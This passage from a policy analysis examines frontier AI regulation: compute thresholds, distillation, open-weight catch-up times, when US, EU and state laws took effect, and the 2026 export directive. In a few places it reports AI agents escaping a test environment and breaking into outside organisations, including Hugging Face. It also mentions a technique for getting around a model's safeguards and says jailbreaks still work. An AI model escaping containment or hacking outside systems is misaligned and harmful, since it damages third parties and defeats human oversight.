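DeepSeek-V3's training compute was a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. If the model had used all its parameters for every token, the total would have been about 6 × 10^25 floating-point operations, well over the EU's threshold.

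A month later DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and let anyone download it. R1 rivalled OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost, according to a summary in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Epoch AI estimates that a May 2025 version took 4.0 × 10^24 operations to train, including the training added to V3. So 15 months after the executive order, one of the world's best models fell below both thresholds.

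### Which models crossed the lines

Most leading developers don't publish their training compute. Epoch AI estimates it from the size of the model and its training data, or from the chips used and the length of training. When it lacks those details, it often estimates compute from benchmark scores. When Epoch AI tried this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

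An error of that size could put GPT-4.5 on either side of the American threshold. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 6.4 × 10^25, and 2.2 times that is 1.4 × 10^26. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* puts GPT-4.5's pretraining compute at ten times GPT-4's, which would be about 2 × 10^26. OpenAI presumably knows the figure, so the uncertainty is more of a problem for outsiders checking the thresholds than for a regulator who can demand it.

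The compute estimates in the table come from Epoch AI, including its later data. The dates are release dates, and each model would have crossed a threshold earlier, during training.

| Model | Released | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Over 10^25? | Over 10^26? | Developer's safety decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Yes | No | No elevated safeguards |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 (May version) | No | No | None known |
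| Grok-3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes | None known |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.4 × 10^25 | Yes | Probably not | Ordinary safeguards |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10^25 | Yes | Unclear | Below "High" |
| o3 | April 2025 | No figure | Probably | Unknown | Below "High" |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 (speculative) | Yes | Unclear | ASL-3, for biology |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 (speculative) | Yes | Probably | None published at release |
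| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | August 2025 | No figure | Probably | Unknown | Warning level, for biology |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 (speculative) | Yes | Probably not | "High", for biology |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | No | No | None known |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | No figure | Probably | Probably | Restricted release, for hacking |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | No figure | Probably | Probably | "Critical", for hacking |

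The last two entries are guesses based on the trend. Epoch AI lists Grok 4's training run as the largest known, but other companies may have done larger runs without disclosing them. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, and the strongest models from Anthropic and OpenAI are likely to be among them.

### Misses and false alarms

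By the middle of 2025, Epoch AI had found 33 models that it thought exceeded the EU's compute threshold, and another 22 that might. Only one of the 33, Claude Opus 4, seems to have been released under stricter biological safeguards, so as a prediction of biological danger the threshold would have been wrong for about 32 of them. Those included the 2023 chatbot model Inflection-2 and the video generators Sora and Veo.

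Far fewer models crossed the American threshold of 10^26 operations. Grok-3 was the first that Epoch AI estimated to be above it, and it came out a month after President Trump revoked the executive order. Its developer, xAI, published no danger rating when it released Grok 4, and none is known for Grok-3, so we can't say whether either model was a false alarm.

If developers' own decisions determine which models mattered, the EU threshold probably missed none of the models in the table. The US threshold probably missed GPT-5, which OpenAI treated as "High" in biology. It may also have missed Claude Opus 4, whose compute Epoch AI estimates at between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26.

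Developers' decisions are an incomplete guide, though, because the companies behind the best small models seldom published any. Comparing capabilities is another way to find models the thresholds missed. Claude Opus 4 scores 143.4 on Epoch AI's capabilities index. Between July 2025 and January 2026, Chinese companies released at least five open-weight models that score higher and that Epoch AI estimates at below 10^25 FLOP. The first was a version of Alibaba's Qwen3, at 145.8. The highest scorer was Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, at 148.2, slightly above Grok 4, which took about 86 times as much compute.

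The margins of error on these scores are several points wide, and a general index doesn't measure how much information about viruses a model can provide, so the comparison can't establish that Kimi K2.5 was as dangerous as Claude Opus 4. But since Anthropic could not rule out the danger for Claude Opus 4, a regulator would have wanted Kimi K2.5 tested too, and neither threshold required it.

### Training that moved out of pretraining

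One reason for these misses is that developers now get more of a model's ability from training after pretraining. In 2024, about four months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pretraining compute, because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much. They did not expect the link between compute and risk to break abruptly.

According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), the new methods let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. In its example, a developer could cut pretraining spending from $200 million to $20 million while still spending $2 million on later training. The tenfold figure is rough and varies by task. If it is about right, a model that would once have needed 10^26 FLOP, the American threshold, now needs little more than 10^25, the European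 one.

Before GPT-5, each generation of GPT used about 100 times the compute of the one before. GPT-5 used only about three times as much as GPT-4. Epoch AI attributes this to competition and lack of time, and nothing suggests that OpenAI was trying to stay under a threshold. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but that Grok 4 was not clearly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, perhaps because xAI's methods were less efficient.

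Later training can also produce a new model without new pretraining. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which has the same base model as its predecessor. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company as saying "every gain comes from post-training". By October GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's measure of hacking ability. A rule that counted only pretraining compute would treat the two versions as the same model.

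Training thresholds exclude the computation a model uses to answer questions. Producing a token takes about two operations for each parameter the model uses, so a model that uses 37 billion parameters per token needs about 3.7 × 10^18 operations to make a thousand 50,000-token attempts at a problem. That is about a millionth of the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3. Yet o1 did best on the AIME mathematics exam when it had a thousand attempts at each question.

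### Better methods and cheaper chips

Developers also keep finding ways to use less compute in pretraining to reach a given capability. If efficiency doubles every year, as Amodei assumed in 2023, a model that took 10^25 FLOP to train in 2023 takes about 1.3 × 10^24 in 2026. A fixed threshold therefore lets through more capable models each year. The white paper suggested a threshold that would fall automatically as models became more efficient. The American and European rules instead left it to officials to change the threshold.

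It isn't obvious whether the compute threshold should go up or down. Chips get cheaper, so each year more companies can afford to train models above a fixed threshold. Epoch AI projected that more than 200 models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2030, many of them presumably far behind the best models of the day. Raising the threshold would exempt the developers of those weaker models but miss more of the small, efficient ones. Lowering it would catch more of the efficient models but also cover more developers who are far behind.

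### Distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. The teacher answers a large number of questions, ideally showing its reasoning, and the student learns to predict those answers as it would any other text. Because the teacher can already solve the problems, the student can pick up much of the skill with far less compute than it would need without a teacher.

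In March 2023, researchers at Stanford trained a version of Meta's LLaMA on answers from one of OpenAI's models, in an attempt to recreate ChatGPT for less than $600. Training on a better model's answers also takes little compute. At the standard estimate of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, training a 30-billion-parameter model on 10 billion tokens of those answers would take 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3.

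Distillation also makes it unclear which compute to count. If a company uses 10^26 FLOP to train a teacher model and a tiny fraction of that to train a student, the student's ability depends on both. Epoch AI asks whether the student's total should include the teacher's training. Leaving it out would make the student look harmless by its compute total, but including it would require a small company that used a rival's model as the teacher to report a figure it has no way of knowing.

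### How fast abilities spread

Distillation and better methods both help other developers catch up, which was the white paper's proliferation argument. The paper's rule of thumb was that others match or beat a new result within one to two years. By 2026 open-weight models, which are the hardest to control, were catching up in well under a year.

| Who measured it | What they compared | Lag of open-weight models |
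|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | About 4 months |
| CAISI, 2026 | General capability of GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

In June 2026, Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found it similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and similar at hacking to Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. Such comparisons can make open-weight models look closer to closed ones than they are, since developers can train for well-known tests. When progress is fast, a lag of months may also mean a large difference in ability. CAISI rated GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

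The spread of particular abilities is easier to date. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack. The first open-weight model to finish it, Kimi K3, did so three and a half months later, in July (NIST, 2026). Kimi K3 succeeded in only one of ten attempts, while the best closed models succeeded in six or seven.

Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks from security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. It did so for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

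The proliferation claim was therefore right about the direction but underestimated the speed. The white paper also warned that someone might take an open model just below a compute threshold and train it past it. It suggested light duties for open models trained with a tenth or even a hundredth of the threshold's compute. With a threshold of 10^26, a cutoff at a tenth would still have missed DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2.5, but a cutoff at a hundredth would have covered both.

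### Repairs to the rules

The EU's law had some protection against these problems from the start. A recital, which guides interpretation of the law, says the compute count should include fine-tuning and generating synthetic data as well as pretraining. Heim and Koessler thought in 2024 that this was unnecessary and impractical. The broader count looks wiser now that training after pretraining takes a growing share of total compute.

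The law also lets the European Commission designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, as CSIS notes, and lets a developer argue that a model above it poses no such risk. In principle, the Commission could therefore have designated Kimi K2.5. But somebody would first have to notice such a model without the threshold to flag it.

Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original training did. This spares the thousands of businesses that make small adjustments. For a model like DeepSeek-V3, a third is about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, so the distillation example above would be hundreds of times below that threshold.

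California kept the threshold of 10^26 operations in SB 53, the frontier AI law it passed in 2025, but counts fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other later changes towards it. Even with that training included, GPT-5 would still fall below the threshold on Epoch AI's estimate. The law reserves its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

A revenue test is harder to escape through engineering than a compute threshold, because making a model more efficient doesn't reduce its developer's revenue. The bipartisan draft bill released in Congress in June 2026 uses the same $500 million figure. Developers above it would have to publish how they judge and manage catastrophic risks, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). But a revenue test can miss a small company that releases a very capable open-weight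 model. The White House's voluntary reviews of new models reportedly leave out open-weight models too, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

### Thresholds as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds reply that nobody should have expected the number to identify dangerous models. Heim and Koessler call it an initial filter that picks out models for closer study, before tests of what each model can do determine the safeguards. They compare it with pollution rules under which a certain concentration of a contaminant triggers a full study rather than an immediate clean-up. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise argues that compute should not directly determine high-stakes decisions, and praises the American and European rules for mostly following this principle.

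This is a good answer to the false alarms. If evaluating a model properly cost $2 million (an invented figure), testing all 33 models on Epoch AI's list would cost $66 million. Each model took at least $7 million of computing to train at 2024 prices, and many took several times that. Finding the one that needed stricter safeguards would have been worth the expense. The argument would fail if crossing the threshold brought a licence requirement or a long delay, because the developers of the other 32 models would have faced a heavy burden for no benefit.

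Further testing can correct the error when a compute threshold flags a model that poses little risk, but not when the threshold misses a risky one. A model below the threshold gets no further testing unless its developer chooses to examine it or an official intervenes.

The order in which models arrive makes the misses somewhat less serious. R1 followed o1, and Kimi K3 followed Claude Mythos Preview. In both cases, a company with a great deal of compute developed the ability first, and a cheaper model at least partly matched it within months. A regulator who tests the largest models can therefore learn what smaller ones will soon be able to do. The lags measured in 2025 and 2026 leave about three to seven months to patch software or tighten controls on laboratory supplies before anyone can download a model with that ability.

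## When the laws took effect and what models could do by then

A regulator can act on a few months' warning only if it has a law to act under. When Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, neither the United States nor the European Union had a safety rule for frontier models in force. By April 2026, when Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public, the EU and California both had such rules in force, but no official could yet use them to block a release.

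### From proposal to first duty

| Rule | Proposed | Adopted | First duties for developers | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (US) | – | October 2023 | January 2024 | Revoked 20 January 2025 |
| AI Act, general-purpose models (EU) | April 2021 | June 2024 | 2 August 2025 | Powers from 2 August 2026; first known inquiries in October 2026 |
| SB 1047 (California) | February 2024 | Vetoed September 2024 | Planned for 1 January 2025 | – |
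| SB 53 (California) | January 2025 | September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | No known case |
| RAISE Act (New York) | March 2025 | December 2025 | 1 January 2027 | Not yet in force |

President Biden's order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start collecting reports from developers. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, 122 days before Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards. The order covered training that was planned or under way, so xAI probably owed the government a report on Grok-3, which Epoch AI estimates was the first model to cross the order's compute threshold. Most state bills still take their compute threshold from the order, according to CSIS.

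The EU added its duties for general-purpose models to the AI Act late, and nearly left them out. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, recounts that France proposed covering such models, but about 18 months later joined Germany and Italy in calling for self-regulation instead. By then France had a promising AI company, Mistral. Cédric O, a Mistral co-founder and former minister, warned that high compliance costs could kill the company. The duties survived, but developers have until August 2027 to bring models released by 2 August 2025 into compliance.

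Illinois had also approved a frontier AI bill, SB 315, by June 2026. Similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts were at earlier stages.

### Lead times

A rule's lead time is how long before the appearance of the capability it targets the rule takes effect, and it is negative if the rule comes later. Nobody can observe the exact day a capability appears, so the table uses three public markers. The first is the activation of ASL-3 on 22 May 2025, which concerned biology. The other two, which concerned hacking, are Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and the report on 2 September 2026 that OpenAI now considered GPT-6 Astra to have reached its "Critical" level.

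| Rule | Days before or after ASL-3 | Days before or after Mythos Preview | Days before or after the "Critical" rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, as planned | +141 | +461 | +609 |
| EU duties | −72 | +248 | +396 |
| SB 53 | −224 | +96 | +244 |
| EU enforcement powers | −437 | −117 | +31 |
| RAISE Act | −589 | −269 | −121 |

Whether a law came in time can depend on the marker used. SB 53 took effect more than seven months after ASL-3 and three months before Claude Mythos Preview. The EU's enforcement powers came more than a year after ASL-3 but a month before the "Critical" rating.

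All three markers are open to objection. Anthropic activated ASL-3 because it could not rule out a danger, so the first column may measure the delay from a false alarm. People who care only about catastrophic harm have no date to count from yet, and by their standard all of these rules are still early. The 2023 white paper called for duties to begin during development, which would move the starting date earlier than the one in the table. If a rule has to be in force four months before a release to affect how the developer trains and tests the model, SB 53 was about three weeks late even for Claude Mythos Preview.

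The figure of 72 days also understates the EU's delay, because models released before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. For Claude Opus 4, that is 802 days after Anthropic applied ASL-3 to it. The extra two years apply to all three of the models for which developers first raised biological safeguards: Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which came out one day before the duties began.

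### How long the rules took to write

These dates also help to test the 2023 argument for starting to regulate at once, which holds if a working regime takes about as long to build as the danger takes to arrive. Amodei estimated that the danger in biology would arrive in two to three years, and Bengio estimated that a regime would take well over five years to build.

The EU's first duties for general-purpose models took effect four years and three months after its first proposal, and the Commission could not fine anyone for another year. That is fairly close to Bengio's estimate, although the AI Act also covers many other uses of AI. California took only 23 months to get from the introduction of SB 1047 to the first duties under SB 53, even with a veto in between.

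If Congress had started work on the day Amodei testified and moved at California's pace, its rules would have taken effect in late June 2025, a month after Anthropic activated ASL-3 and a month before the start of the period Amodei had forecast. Congress is usually slower. So for a law as modest as SB 53, R was about as long as the shorter end of Amodei's estimate, and anyone who took that estimate seriously had good reason to start immediately.

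R is much shorter for simpler rules. Biden's reporting requirement took about three months, and a president could have issued another one quickly when the evidence got worse. The case for urgency was therefore stronger for demanding proposals such as licensing, which need a new agency and trained inspectors, than for disclosure. Yet governments mostly passed disclosure laws and did not introduce licensing.

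### What the laws made developers do

By the time of Claude Mythos Preview, the EU and California mainly required developers to assess their models, publish or document their safety plans, and report serious incidents. The AI Act also requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to reduce those risks and keep the models secure, but it leaves the details to a voluntary Code of Practice. Companies that sign the code must bring in outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or they can't find suitable experts.

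SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. They must also disclose whether outsiders evaluated a model, but they don't have to arrange an outside evaluation. CSIS reports that legislators in California and New York considered making these evaluations compulsory but dropped the idea when industry objected. Illinois kept the requirement for outside evaluations.

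Developers in California normally have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York allows 72 hours in ordinary cases. The EU's code has four deadlines, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for harm to health, property or the environment.

The penalties differ far more than the deadlines. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company with billions in revenue. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its annual revenue, which would be $1.2 billion for a company with $40 billion in revenue. A fine of that size could plausibly persuade a company to delay a model, but the European Commission could not impose one until August 2026.

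These duties would probably have changed few, if any, releases by Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. All three companies had already published safety frameworks and were testing for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards and later withheld Claude Mythos Preview, though no law required either step.

The duties should matter more for companies that had been doing less. CSIS cites the Future of Life Institute's 2025 index of company practices, which found that only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities related to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism. The clearest example of a release that a law might have changed is Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025 without any safety information. SB 53 would have made xAI publish a framework and a report on the model, which might have shamed the company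 into adding safeguards but would not have required them. However, Grok 4 came out about three weeks before the EU's duties took effect and almost six months before SB 53 did.

Another weakness of reporting deadlines is that a developer can report only the incidents it notices. SB 53 was already in force when Claude broke into an outside organisation's systems in January 2026, but Anthropic did not discover the break-in until August.

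### The year between SB 1047 and SB 53

California could have had a stronger law in force before any of these releases. SB 1047 would have required the developer of a very large model to write a safety plan before training it and to be able to shut it down completely. The bill would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm. It would also have placed duties on auditors and on companies that rent out computing power. Most of these duties would have begun on 1 January 2025, and yearly outside audits would have been required from 1 January 2026.

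Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In a statement that CSIS quotes, he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and "could give the public a false sense of security", since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. DeepSeek's release of R1 less than four months later supported his objection, but it was a better argument for widening the bill than for rejecting it. SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, keeps the same compute threshold and reserves its heavier duties for companies with high revenue. Legislators removed a provision in an early version that would have had the attorney general report on risky smaller developers.

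Newsom also commissioned an expert report on frontier AI policy when he vetoed the bill. The report, published in June 2025, within weeks of Anthropic activating its ASL-3 safeguards, recommended transparency, outside evaluation and whistleblower protection. It noted that evidence of AI's contribution to weapons risks had grown even since its March draft. SB 53 adopted much of the report's approach but did not make outside evaluation compulsory.

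The veto delayed California's first duties by exactly a year. All three biological declarations and the release of Grok 4 came during that year.

SB 1047 would have been more likely to change the release of Grok 4 than that of GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. The bill would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and at least $100 million of computing. On Epoch AI's estimates, Grok 4 would probably have qualified, GPT-5 would probably not, and Claude Opus 4 could have fallen on either side. Even if the bill had covered Claude Opus 4, Anthropic was already doing most of what it required. xAI would have had to test Grok 4 and decide whether the risk was reasonable, and the state's attorney general could have sued if xAI got that decision badly wrong.

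On this evidence, SB 1047 would probably have improved the safeguards on one or two models in 2025, which would have had some value. But no known catastrophe resulted from those models, so the veto does not seem to have done much harm by December 2026. The bill would also have been an unusually demanding law. Experts told CSIS that even staunch European supporters of AI safety would have considered it too burdensome at the time.

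### Washington before and after Claude Mythos Preview

The US government became less willing to regulate AI in 2025, while developers became more worried about their models. Kraus reports that Vice President JD Vance criticised "hand-wringing about safety" at a summit in Paris that February. Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws but dropped it. In July, OpenAI treated a product as "High" risk in biology for the first time. The same month, the White House published a plan to remove "red tape and onerous regulation" and to limit AI funding for states it considered overregulated. An executive order in December set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

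The plan did call for the government to evaluate national security risks in frontier models. But the administration gave few details of how it would do so until Claude Mythos Preview arrived in April 2026.

The model's hacking ability led the White House to consider reviewing the most capable models before release. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said officials were studying an order under which companies would release models only "after they've been proven safe". According to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026), the White House abruptly postponed the signing of a draft order in late May, after inviting AI executives to attend. Trump signed a nearly identical version on 2 June, 56 days after Anthropic announced the model.

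The order, which the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) prints in full, made agencies design a voluntary testing framework within 60 days. It works in three steps:

1. The National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. The developer gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days.
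3. The developer then releases it to trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, whom the government helps to choose.

The May draft had allowed the government up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed order states that it does not authorise any compulsory licensing or approval of new models. It is a drastic change in the administration's attitude, as Cameron says in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (2026), but a developer that ignores the framework breaks no law. The framework also selects models by their hacking ability alone, so it would not cover a model that was dangerous only in biology.

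The government finished the framework by 3 August, although an official would not tell reporters what was in it, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. CAISI, the government's testing centre, had agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release, as it already had with Anthropic and OpenAI. By summer 2026 it had voluntary access to models from most leading American developers.

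### The export directive of June 2026

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government directed Anthropic to suspend access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June and that it had to disable both models for every customer to comply. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

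Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company said the technique had exposed only a few minor software flaws, which other companies' models could also find. This is only Anthropic's account, and the letter gave no details of the government's concern.

The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review, as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reported. The models had been unavailable for more than two weeks.

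The episode shows that the government could take a leading model off the market within hours without any new law, which weakens the claim that it was powerless without a frontier AI statute. But the government had to use export rules designed for a different purpose. It published no standard that the models had failed, and its order about foreigners also cut off American customers. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (Egan, 2026), written by a former government lawyer, calls this use of the controls unprecedented.

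Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said it should do so through a fair and transparent process set out in law. Such a law might have spared hundreds of millions of users the interruption, or at least let them know the reason for it.

### Congress at the end of 2026

By then, members of Congress were working on several bills. Roll Call reported that a bipartisan draft in June would have overridden state AI laws for three years. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Later that month, a House committee approved a bill to make CAISI permanent by law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

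On 23 July, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the FRONTIER Act. It would require safety frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Most of these requirements resemble those in the state laws, but California and New York had left out audits.

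Legislators became more ambitious after OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That month, members of the House proposed letting the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to Baeza Garcia (2026) in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*. In August, another representative, Suhas Subramanyam, sought to add rules on containing models to the FRONTIER Act, according to Kelley (2026) in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*.

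The Senate's talks went further still. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would require developers to design their models with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, was leading the talks with Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. They had not settled how much power the government would hold or who would run the safety tests.

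This comes close to what Altman and Marcus asked the Senate for in May 2023. But lawmakers were still revising their proposals in November 2026, and Congress had passed no frontier AI law by early December. Since the Senate draft would override state laws, a weak final version could leave the country with fewer rules than it has now.

### The first test of the EU's powers

The European Commission began its first known inquiries under the new powers in October 2026. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, reported that the Commission was looking into agents from OpenAI and Anthropic that had hacked outside organisations. By 6 December it had sent both companies requests for information and was still assessing their replies. Formal proceedings could open in December or slip to January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Next Web's *EU readies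 OpenAI and Anthropic probes over agent hacks, Bloomberg reports* (2026).

The Commission may not have the authority it needs, because the AI Act exempts research and both companies' agents broke out during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks, but that some lawyers dispute this. If the lawyers are right, the EU's rules do not cover some of the dangers that arise before release, and the 2023 white paper called for duties above all at that stage.

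### Late, or right to wait

Critics can say that governments were late. Amodei had told the Senate when to expect the biological danger. But by the time three developers strengthened their biological safeguards in 2025, Trump had revoked Biden's reporting requirement, and neither the EU's duties nor California's had taken effect. When the hacking danger arrived, the US government had no suitable law and improvised with export controls.

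Defenders of the delay can argue that governments were right to wait for evidence and then copy methods companies had tried. Amodei said in 2023 that the science of testing was in its infancy, so a detailed law written that year could easily have required the wrong tests. CSIS found that the state bills closest to industry practice became law, while the most burdensome ones failed.

This defence explains the laws' content better than their timing. Anthropic had published a safety framework by September 2023, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 20 leading companies promised to do the same. California did not make such frameworks compulsory until 19 months later. A legislature only waiting for a tested practice to copy could have acted sooner. Copying existing practice also limits what a law can achieve, because the law mostly obliges the leading companies to continue what they already do.

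Federal policy in 2025 also does not look like patient waiting for evidence. When the three developers raised their safeguards that summer, a government waiting for evidence should have become more willing to regulate, but the White House tried to discourage states from regulating. Its response to Claude Mythos Preview looks much more like waiting for evidence, since it changed course within two months of strong new evidence, though only on hacking.

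The EU partly avoided the choice between acting early and waiting by settling the duties and the Commission's powers in 2024 and leaving the testing methods to a code that experts finished in 2025. It had binding duties before California did, and its legislators did not have to guess how to test models that did not yet exist. The EU decided separately to allow an extra year before enforcement and two extra years for existing models, and it could have chosen shorter periods.

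## The case that early rules would have regulated harmless systems

Governments missed little by waiting if the models of 2023 and 2024 were harmless. Critics of the early proposals argue that these models were harmless, and the spread of open-weight models gives them good evidence. In 2023, legislators worried most about GPT-4. In January 2025, 22 months after GPT-4's release, DeepSeek let anyone download R1, a considerably stronger model that had taken about a fifth as much compute to train. By December 2026, R1 had been freely available for almost two years, and no known catastrophe had followed.

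R1's record is better evidence than GPT-4's that these models were harmless. OpenAI could monitor and ban GPT-4's users, which might explain the absence of disasters, but nobody can supervise people who run R1 on their own computers. The critics conclude that a licensing law in 2023 would have delayed useful products and protected large companies from competition without preventing any catastrophe.

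The argument gets weaker as models improve. Kimi K3, the first open-weight model to finish AISI's simulated attack, had been available for only five months by December 2026. A law passed in 2023 would presumably still have applied to such models. Its burden on the harmless models of 2023 and 2024 therefore counts against it, but those are not the only models it would have regulated.

### GPT-2

The critics also had a precedent in GPT-2. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* announced the model in February 2019 and explained that the company would not release the full version because it worried that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam. Amodei, then at OpenAI, co-wrote the post. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI released the smallest of four versions first to give others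 time to study the risks and adapt.

OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November. Its *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported no strong evidence of misuse. People had rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, barely above the 6.72 they gave the next largest version. Withholding the model had also kept it from others only briefly, since OpenAI knew of five groups that had replicated it, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*.

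GPT-2 is a weaker precedent than it first appears. OpenAI feared cheap fake text, not mass casualties, and it asked governments to monitor the technology but did not call for licensing. It delayed releasing the full model for less than nine months, called the decision an experiment, and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. OpenAI also acknowledged that it could not know about every threat, and its research partners showed that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda.

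When Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, from the newsletter of Andrew Ng's company DeepLearning.AI, compared the announcement to OpenAI's in 2019 but said the caution might be justified. Two months later, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) noted that the company had confidentially filed to sell shares just over a week before the release.

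Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, complained that Anthropic had simply added some guardrails and had "played the media like a fiddle". In 2023 he had asked the Senate for pre-release reviews, so distrust of such warnings was not limited to opponents of regulation. But the evidence for the Mythos warning differed from that for GPT-2. As The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* pointed out, Anthropic could show thousands of flaws that its model had found in operating systems and browsers. The model's later release doesn't show that it was harmless, because safeguards can make a model acceptable to release when it would otherwise be too dangerous.

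### The critics' own forecasts

Some prominent critics made claims that events can only partly test. Yann LeCun said in 2023 that debating existential risk was premature while no AI could learn as well as a cat. AI may still not learn that well, but a model doesn't need that ability to break into a company network. Later events have seriously weakened his argument that accumulating errors doomed language models. Ng argued that large companies were promoting fears of extinction to burden their open-source competitors. Testing models can't settle that claim because it concerns the companies' motives.

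The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the most detailed case in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because businesses have to reorganise before they benefit from a new technology. Factories gained little from electric power until their owners redesigned them around production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose "nonproliferation", which limits who can have powerful AI through licences or bans on open-weight models. They prefer resilience, meaning defences that work whoever the attacker is, such as better-protected hospital computers and checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

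Several of their forecasts have done well:

- They said that falling costs and widely shared knowledge would defeat attempts to contain AI capabilities. Open-weight models now trail the best closed ones by a few months.
- They called models' refusals of harmful requests inherently brittle, and jailbreaks still work on the newest models, though less often.
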